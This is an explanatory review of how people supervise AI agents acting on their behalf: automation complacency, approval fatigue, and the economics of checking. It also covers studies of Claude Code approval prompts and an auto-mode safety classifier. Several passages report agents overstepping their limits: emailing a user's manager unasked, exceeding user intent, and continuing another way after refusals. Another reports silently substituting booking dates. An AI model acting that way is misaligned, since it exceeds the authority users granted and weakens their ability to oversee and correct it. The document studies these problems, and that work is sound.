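# Human agency and automation complacency when AI agents act on users' behalf

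## What does it mean to let an AI agent act for you?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using software. It can open websites, run code, send email and spend money, whereas a chatbot only returns text and leaves the rest to the person reading it. Delegation means giving an agent both a task and the authority to take the actions that complete it. Engineers and psychologists have long asked how much people still check and decide once a machine does the work, and that question now applies to ordinary errands done by agents.

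Actual products don't divide neatly into chatbots and agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that during one week in June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, used at least one external tool, as did 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT, the company's chatbot.

AI agents for personal use reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it had previously required a $100 plan. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can order groceries or call customer service on a user's behalf, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in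 its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. A few weeks after launch, just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal Meta data cited in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

Chatbots are still far more common. About half of US adults use them, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 people. Ten million Muse accounts, even if each belongs to a different adult, would represent only a few per cent of adults in the two countries. Delegation has gone further at work. Johnston and colleagues, who work for OpenAI or did the study as its contractors, found that weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Even so, fewer than 1% of active individual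 users had used Codex in the preceding 28 days, against 17.3% of users on organisational accounts, though these figures predate Dots.

### One trip, from request to result

Suppose a traveller in Boston asks a chatbot, in a single sentence, for four days in Lisbon in the second week of May for under $1,500. The chatbot suggests some flights, a neighbourhood and a couple of hotels. The traveller then books on the airline's website by direct manipulation, which means controlling a computer by acting on visible objects such as files, buttons and menus. (People disagree about whether chat gives users more or less agency than direct manipulation.) If the chatbot was wrong about a flight, the mistake will probably show up on the airline's page before the traveller pays.

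An agent starts from the same request and carries it out. It may show a plan first. It searches travel sites, compares fares, fills in the passenger details, pays, writes to the hotel about a late arrival and puts the dates in the traveller's calendar. Then it reports that the trip is booked. By then it has decided many things that weren't in the request, such as the length of the layover, whether the fare is refundable, and whether a quiet hotel is worth a longer walk. Many of these are judgement calls, meaning choices between defensible options with no single correct answer.

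Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that this discretion is inherent in delegation. People delegate in short, under-specified sentences, so the agent has to interpret the request, plan the work, choose actions and report what it did. At any of these stages, it can complete the task in a way the user neither intended nor expected.

Developers decide how often an agent stops to ask the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can set an agent's autonomy, the extent to which it operates without user involvement, separately from its capability, so even a very capable agent can pause before every step. They describe five roles for the user, ordered from least to most agent autonomy. An operator drives the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the steps with the agent and can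 take over at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and does the work. An approver signs off on actions, and an observer watches. The same model could handle the Lisbon request at any of these levels.

### Where a person can still judge

The traveller can exercise judgement at six points between the request and the finished trip, though a given product may omit some of them.

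| Point | What the traveller does | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | States the dates, the budget and anything else that comes to mind | Nobody thinks of everything in advance |
| Approving a plan | Reads "direct flight, central hotel" and changes it | The later actions may depart from the plan |
| Approving single actions | Allows or refuses a $640 payment to an airline | The prompt shows one action, without the alternatives |
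| Watching | Follows the searches and stops the agent when it picks the wrong airport | The agent works faster than a person can read |
| Reviewing the result | Compares the confirmation with the calendar | The agent's own report may leave things out |
| Undoing | Cancels the hotel and books another | Some fares are non-refundable, and nobody can recall a sent email |

These points depend on one another. For example, the type of fare determines whether the traveller can undo the booking, and the agent may have chosen the fare an hour earlier without asking.

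A system has a human in the loop when a person must approve, correct or take over at set points. The usual method is an approval prompt, in which the agent asks for permission to take one specific action. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that subscribers in the US can approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet.

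Some of the six points apply less well to newer products. Keverenge describes standing assignments, such as keeping an eye on an internet bill, that continue after the user has closed the app. Nobody is watching then, and the request may be weeks old. OpenAI also advertises help that arrives before the user has asked for that particular job. Much then depends on the approval prompt. Watching also gets harder at work when people run several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more simultaneously at some point each week.

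Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that approval prompts can provide enough oversight. Users have to oversee the agent while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. As prompts pile up, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Theirs is a position paper that relies on other people's studies for evidence.

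### Complacency, bias, over-reliance and over-delegation

Writers on automation have several terms for what goes wrong at these points and often use them loosely. The Lisbon trip helps distinguish them.

Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. For example, a traveller whose agent has booked five trips correctly might not open the confirmation for the sixth. This is complacency even if the sixth booking is correct, because the term refers only to the checking. Human-factors researchers have studied complacency experimentally for decades.

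Automation bias is following a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, an agent reports that there is no direct flight on Thursday, and the traveller accepts a connecting flight even though the airline's timetable, open in another tab, lists a direct one. People can make this mistake even when they are paying full attention.

Over-reliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong or that does not fit the user's needs. For example, an agent might book a hotel on the fourth floor of a building without a lift, and a traveller with a bad knee might accept it. Complacency and bias both lead to over-reliance, but it also occurs when the traveller makes an honest effort to check the booking and overlooks the stairs.

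Over-delegation is handing over more tasks, or more authority, than the user would choose if the consequences were clear. Suppose a traveller connects a whole mailbox so that the agent can find a frequent-flyer number. The agent finds it, but also emails the traveller's manager to ask for the Friday off. The flights may still be exactly right. Reliance and authority are separate, a distinction *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) also draws. A user's trust can match what a system is able to do while the permissions go well beyond what the user meant to give. The sensible amount of authority also varies within one errand. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, gives the example of a user who would gladly delegate calendar scheduling but not sending email. Mittal and colleagues cite a study by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted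 an agent's overstepping even though they rated the final result as successful.

The remedy depends on which of these has happened. The traveller would have caught the stairs by reading the confirmation more closely, but to stop the email to the manager, they needed narrower permissions for the agent or a prompt before sending.

Users can check an agent's work and still miss errors. A silent defect is an error in finished work that triggers no warning and passes the visible checks. For example, an agent might book a flight on the right dates and within budget but put the name Kate on the ticket when the name on the passport is Katherine, and the user might not notice until the airport. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users about different failures of delegated work. The failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The study measured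 perceptions and did not test whether participants could catch a planted error.

A human reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs they put right, and their spoil rate is the share of right outputs they make wrong. Suppose a travel office reviews 100 bookings made by an AI agent, 10 of them wrong. The reviewer fixes 6 of the 10, a catch rate of 60%, but also changes 9 of the 90 good bookings into bad ones, a spoil rate of 10%. The office ends up with 13 wrong bookings, 3 more than if it had left them all alone. Neither rate means much for judgement calls, which have no right answer. The test for those is whether the traveller got to choose.

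### Three senses of agency

User agency is a person's ability to get what they want done, to decide what matters in it, and to see, stop and undo it. Researchers also use "agency" for something different, the feeling of being in control. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (2025), a review of work on human-computer interaction, says the literature often conflates agency with control, and highlights a distinction between experience and material reality from earlier work by Bennett and colleagues. There are three separate questions to ask about the Lisbon trip: how much the traveller can get done, which of the choices the traveller made, and how far the traveller feels in control.

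An agent gets more done for people partly by making choices they would otherwise have made themselves. Someone with no free evenings can get a holiday they would never have organised, but they won't have picked the airline or the neighbourhood. If the agent asks about every layover, though, the user is left with much of the work. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who had to babysit an agent so closely that the job took several times longer than doing it alone. Delegating doesn't have to mean giving up the choices people care about. A traveller who cares only about the neighbourhood can name it in the request and leave the rest to the agent.

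People's feelings don't reliably follow either of these. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a high level of computer assistance lowered people's sense of agency even when it helped them reach their goals. Conversely, gamblers place higher bets when they start the bet themselves, though the odds are the same. An approval prompt might similarly make the traveller feel in charge by providing a button to press, even when the agent has already discarded every alternative.

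Didion and colleagues ran two experiments on people who instruct a computer that then acts. In one, participants pressed the spacebar or, as a more specific instruction, an arrow key, and the computer responded with a command in a synthetic voice. The other used a game, to make the outcome matter more to the player. Since asking people how they feel can change the answer, the researchers had participants estimate time intervals. People tend to perceive a deliberate action and its effect as closer together in time than they are, a tendency psychologists call intentional binding and treat as a sign of felt agency. Participants' estimates showed this sign for the computer's initial action but not for the final outcome. When asked directly afterwards, however, participants did judge that they had caused the outcome, provided that it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. Pressing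 a key is very different from asking an agent to book a holiday, but if the result carries over, a traveller who typed one vague sentence may not regard the non-refundable hotel booking as their own doing.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, each of whom rated nine everyday scenarios from a set of 45. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional work. Wheeler and colleagues conclude from the written answers that people often want the AI to do much of a task while they keep some involvement, oversight or the final say. Their coding of those answers only partly supports the claim that people want the final say. Two thirds of the answers asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to do the task itself (one answer could count under both), but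 only 8.8% explicitly reserved review, approval or a veto. Some of the other respondents may have assumed that the agent would ask before paying.

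## Why do people stop checking a system that usually works?

A person who has the final say over an agent's work still has to check the work before using it. Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied why people stop checking, mostly in control rooms and cockpits. They tend to attribute it to the limits of attention. The economic explanation is that checking takes time, and most of that time is wasted if a system is nearly always right. Both explanations can be true of the same person, but they lead to different views of whether that person has done anything wrong.

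### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers may automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, and then ask people to supervise the machine. The paper covers process industries, with some examples from aircraft. Designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and call for help or take over when it goes wrong.

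Bainbridge, citing experiments that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Plants therefore use alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails, and operators won't watch the equipment closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) concluded from decades of research that vigilance deteriorates quickly and that motivation often can't prevent it.

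The operator also can't confirm in real time that a computer is following fully specified rules correctly, because the computer works faster and takes more into account. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the job, it is hard to see what the operator should base that verdict on.

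Automation can also hide a failure. A controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault will hold the readings steady until the fault is out of control, so Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. Similarly, if a hotel has no rooms on the requested dates, an AI agent might book the nearest available dates and report that it booked the hotel.

Not all operators became inattentive. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Bainbridge also describes a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

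Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, including the point that operators lose their skills. The comparison is imperfect because Bainbridge's operator watches a process as it runs, whereas people often look at an agent's work only when it has finished, and the half-hour limit comes from studies of watching. Reviewing finished work may cause a similar problem. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at George Washington University's business school, predicts that reviewers who find nothing wrong day after day will tune out. This is an expert's opinion, unsupported by an experiment.

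### What happens to attention

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported what it described as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants were supposed to catch those. For some participants, the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected, stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

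After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. The constant reliability was low in some cases and high in others, so a good record can't be the only cause. Steady behaviour seems to matter too, perhaps because it lets people settle on an opinion of the system and stop revising that opinion.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. They missed failures when they also had to steer and manage fuel, which suggests that they had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it.

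Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that attention plays a central role in both complacency and automation bias. Automation bias leads people to make errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also found that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals, so a second reviewer won't necessarily catch what the first one misses.

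Spending two hours in a simulator in the early 1990s is very different from spending months with an agent that writes email. But people who use agents usually do have other things to attend to, since freeing up time is much of the reason to delegate. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else and coming back only to inspect the result. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background.

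### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people turn their attention elsewhere when a machine takes over, then automating more of the job should leave them less prepared for the machine's failures. Automation researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which supported the effect. Each study compared different degrees of automation on the same task. More automation improved performance and reduced workload as long as the system worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and had less situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what state the system was in and what it was doing.

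The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went beyond analysing information and selected actions, which agents do constantly. The evidence on failures was limited, though. Only nine of the 18 studies measured how people performed after the automation failed, and three of those found no effect.

Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on licensed nuclear operators carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale power plant simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. More automation didn't reduce the crews' workload or worsen their performance when something failed.

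Wickens and colleagues replied that the study hadn't tested their claim, because the failure was in a plant valve and the automation, a computerised system that helped crews work through test procedures, never failed. A good system might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but that reveals little about what the crew would do if the system skipped a step or recommended a wrong one. Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study didn't measure routine performance and that eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference. They said the awareness test should have had operators report what the readings were, rather than which ones were important. But the operators did rate themselves as more out of the loop as automation increased.

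The objection about the valve is strong, because testing what happens when automation fails requires automation that fails. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they consider the question open in those settings. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in a reply to another researcher, Kaber, arguing that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so the 18 studies can't support any conclusions about complex work. Most people who use an agent to book travel or tidy a spreadsheet have no licence or simulator training, which makes them more like the students than the nuclear crews.

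### When a check is worth the time

Even a person with perfect concentration would have reason to check a reliable system less. Let p be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss if the error goes through, d the chance that a check finds the error, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. With one, the person pays c every time and still loses L whenever the check misses an error, for an expected cost of c + p·(1 − d)·L. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when

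p·d·L > c

Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of its tasks wrong, a check finds 60% of the errors, and an error takes two hours to sort out. Then a check is worth doing only if it takes less than about 22 seconds. If an error takes 40 hours to sort out, the limit is about 7 minutes. The table shows how much this limit depends on the estimates.

| Situation | p | d | L | Longest check that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
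| Small loss | 0.5% | 0.6 | 2 hours | 22 seconds |
| Large loss | 0.5% | 0.6 | 40 hours | 7 minutes |
| Higher error rate | 3% | 0.6 | 2 hours | 2 minutes 10 seconds |
| Inattentive reviewer | 0.5% | 0.2 | 2 hours | 7 seconds |
| One error in 100 costs 2,000 hours, the rest 2 hours | 0.5% | 0.6 | 22 hours on average | 4 minutes |

The rule assumes that fixing an error takes no time once someone has found it, and that the reviewer never spoils a correct output. With the figures in the first row, a reviewer who wrongly changed one correct output in 330, losing the same two hours each time, would cancel the whole benefit of checking.

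People also have to decide when to stop checking. In the example of the 40-hour loss, if the first minute of checking finds 40% of errors and another four minutes raise that to 60%, the full check saves about seven minutes on average, more than the five it takes. But the last four minutes of checking save less than two and a half, so the person should stop after the first minute.

Long tasks can take a very long time to check. Hall describes a hypothetical agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. With an error rate of 0.5% and a 60% chance of finding each error, that check would be worthwhile only if an undetected error did more harm than losing about 3,700 hours of work.

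The people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described informal reasoning similar to this. They checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or confident in the AI. One checked the system's work at first, then decided to leave the job to it after it had done well. These are recollections from a dozen people, so they can show that some users think this way but not how common it is.

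### Where the estimates go wrong

Users rarely know an agent's error rate, so they infer it from past success. A short record is weak evidence, because an agent that gets 3% of tasks wrong still has about a one in five chance of completing 50 in a row without a mistake. A user who concludes from such a run that the rate is 0.5% will spend a sixth as much time checking as they should. The record also counts unnoticed errors as successes. A user who checks less will find fewer errors, which makes the agent look more reliable and further checking seem less worthwhile.

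Error rates can also change. Tan and colleagues discuss automation whose reliability drops without any explicit sign, so operators have to infer the change from a few scattered errors while they work. Someone who has moved from routine hotel bookings to visa applications has a similar problem, because the agent's record on hotels is weak evidence of how well it handles visas. A visible failure can correct an overconfident user. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

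The chance of catching an error, d, also falls with the error rate, p, if reviewers lose concentration as errors become rare. Suppose the error rate drops from 5% to 0.5% and the chance of catching an error drops from 60% to 20%. With a two-hour loss, the longest worthwhile check shrinks thirtyfold, from 3 minutes 36 seconds to 7 seconds, although errors are only ten times rarer. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, suggests planting errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Bainbridge had earlier warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it.

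A reviewer may bear only part of the loss from an error. If a company loses 40 hours to an error but the employee who approved it loses only two, the employee has reason to spend only 22 seconds on a check that is worth 7 minutes to the company. Wolters Kluwer, an information services company, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. The most common answers were automation bias (34%) and misaligned incentives (27%). Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, connected the two, saying that people whose employers reward them for speed will probably defer to the AI.

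Very large losses are hard to learn about from experience. In the last row of the table, the 2,000-hour error happens once in 20,000 tasks. A person who delegates ten tasks a day would wait more than five years for it on average. Until then, every error they see loses them two hours, so 22 seconds of checking seems like plenty, although the true figure is about 4 minutes.

### Is complacency real, or a label?

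If checking less is sometimes the right decision, a missed error doesn't prove that anyone was complacent. Someone could make every worthwhile check and still miss 40% of errors. Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect signals, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety investigations. Aerossurance asks whether the word is just a convenient label for impatient investigators. An investigator who uses it can end up reasoning in a circle, inferring complacency from a missed fault and then citing complacency as the reason it was missed.

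One way to judge whether people check too rarely is to first work out how often they should. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004) did this for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks. Bagheri and Jamieson applied it to data from earlier experiments and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But these people's monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency as the cause of the poor performance.

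That result counts against the idea that people start out careful and grow lax. They may still have checked too little throughout, although they could also have monitored poorly by looking too often or at the wrong moments. The baseline is also debatable. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas under the simple rule above, a lower error rate always shortens the check worth making.

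The charge that the concept blames people is fairly easy to answer. Coney describes complacency as a predictable result of how people adapt to reliable systems, not a character flaw. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise explain it through attention, which places much of the responsibility on whoever designed the job. The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues also avoids the circularity, because it set the pattern of reliability in advance and compared groups. It shows that constant reliability leads people to miss more failures. It is harder to establish whether those people were checking too little, because steering and managing the fuel also benefited from their attention.

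Whether the traveller who doesn't open the sixth confirmation is complacent depends on how much work and worry a mistake would cause. If the booking is a non-refundable flight and a mistake would cause 20 hours of work and worry, a check is worth more than three and a half minutes at the rates used above. Reading the confirmation takes about one minute, so skipping it is complacent. If the booking is a hotel room that the traveller can cancel for free and replace in half an hour, the check is worth about five seconds, so leaving the email unopened is reasonable.

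## How well do users supervise agents in practice?

Researchers studying how much people check agents' work have so far mostly observed programmers. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and the developer of a coding agent can log every approval, refusal and interruption. Researchers have also planted errors in experiments and recorded who noticed them.

### Approvals and interruptions

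Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could also turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

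Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. According to Anthropic, beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

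An interruption shows that the user was present, but not that they stepped in at the right moment or noticed everything that needed attention. Some interruptions had little to do with mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action.

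Users can intervene less without getting worse work. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Most turns are also short enough to follow, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, which is long enough for users to turn their attention elsewhere.

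People were less involved in complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, a person took some part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits. All these data come from late 2025 and early 2026 and involve older models than people use now.

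Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts according to Anthropic's undated engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people approve single actions by reflex. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of those rules are broad enough to cover almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

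A high approval rate isn't by itself evidence of complacency. If one requested action in 200 is unwanted, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of prompts and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%, so the approval rate alone can hardly distinguish them. The figure for plans is more informative, because it shows that Claude Code's users do object to some of what it proposes. But a plan contains many judgement calls, so it gives users more to disagree with than a single action such as running the project's tests. Users might also send back a perfectly good plan just to ask for something extra.

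### A planted dangerous command

Planting a dangerous approval prompt is a better way to test whether people read them. Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers in an environment that existed only for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

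Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, a feature in which a separate AI model judges each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It therefore missed 116 commands, of which testers refused only 6. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

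Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but it can't be the main reason for the low overall refusal rate, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

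Anthropic had an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. It commissioned the study, decided which results to publish, and published them while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. It was also promoting the feature as a way to let agents work for longer.

The testers also had almost nothing to lose by skipping a check, because they were working in a disposable environment with nothing of their own to protect. A programmer with access to an employer's customer database has far more reason to read a command before approving it. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would stop a dangerous command at work, though it shows that a prompt can fail badly even when the danger is plain to anyone who reads it.

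Anthropic gives both catch rates for this test but not how often harmless commands were blocked, and a useless system that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's engineering post has figures for a version of auto mode that ran on an older model, Sonnet 4.6. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' real work, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automatic check had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic concedes in the post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews each action carefully. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

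Evidence from real projects partly answers the objection about the testers, since these users had something to lose. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety systems didn't flag.

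Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe. He also points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the same announcement's claim that auto mode protects users against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

### Approving everyday actions

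People can do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited US residents who didn't work in the software industry. In one group, 34 participants approved or refused each of 18 actions by an agent during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, and participants refused 59.6% of these, more than four times the testers' catch rate. They allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, for a spoil rate of about 6%. They took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about 8 seconds per prompt.

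Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read recent bank transactions, and only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan classified actions by whether the task required them, so some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant might have welcomed the phone call even though the task didn't require it.

Participants approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, even though conditions were good for careful reading. The prompts described each action in plain language and gave the data, recipient or amount of money involved. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants didn't see long runs of harmless prompts. They had also just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to take, ask about or avoid. Finally, they had no other work to do, and in the earlier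 flight simulations people caught most failures when monitoring was their only task.

### How programmers say they decide

Programmers say they pay closer attention to some prompts than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those who answered, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. (Respondents could choose several answers.) About a third said they look at which file the request names, and a quarter that they look mainly at the command or title.

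Just over three quarters of the programmers said they check more closely when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, and it could produce a 97% approval rate without any carelessness. But it can't easily explain the result of Anthropic's test, because the planted command was clearly dangerous and a selective reader should have stopped at it. Either the testers behaved differently from these programmers, or the programmers are less selective than they believe.

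A third of participants admitted they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool, and one more described shipping code without reading it when a delivery was due in three hours. If people approve because they are tired or in a hurry, their approvals are weak evidence of what they want. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers of systems that learn from past decisions against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

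In the survey, 61.7% of the programmers also said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% said they would never grant access to email or other personal information, and 56.1% said they would never grant administrator privileges. Consumer agents such as Dots, by contrast, offer to send email on the user's behalf. The survey can't show whether these programmers would still refuse if an agent asked for access halfway through a useful task.

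Refusing an agent's request may not keep it within the user's limits either. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits the refusals were meant to set. Users often want an agent to find another way, for example when it can finish a job without opening a confidential file. But a user who refuses a command may be rejecting only that command or the whole approach, and a "deny" button doesn't indicate which.

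These programmers also supervise agents in ways other than approval prompts. 69.2% said they step in while the agent works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits beforehand. Two in five said they let the agent run with little active monitoring at least some of the time. These figures are self-reported. The respondents were volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to respond.

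### Reviewing finished code

Nearly three quarters of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they review an agent's changes by hand. A good review could make up for a careless approval, at least when the action is reversible. After interviewing AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well such reviews work in an experiment with 36 participants, all of whom had at least basic Python skills. Most rated themselves as intermediate programmers, 6 as beginners and 7 as advanced.

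Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another and code that failed visibly for the third. Participants couldn't submit their work until the code passed an automatic check, but the code with silent defects passed it. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it or question the agent.

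One task was to calculate a member's balance from a list of charges, some of which the club had refunded or cancelled. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and a refund of the same amount would see that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which Dissanayake and colleagues had usable results. The researchers traced what people did in each case.

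| How the review ended | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
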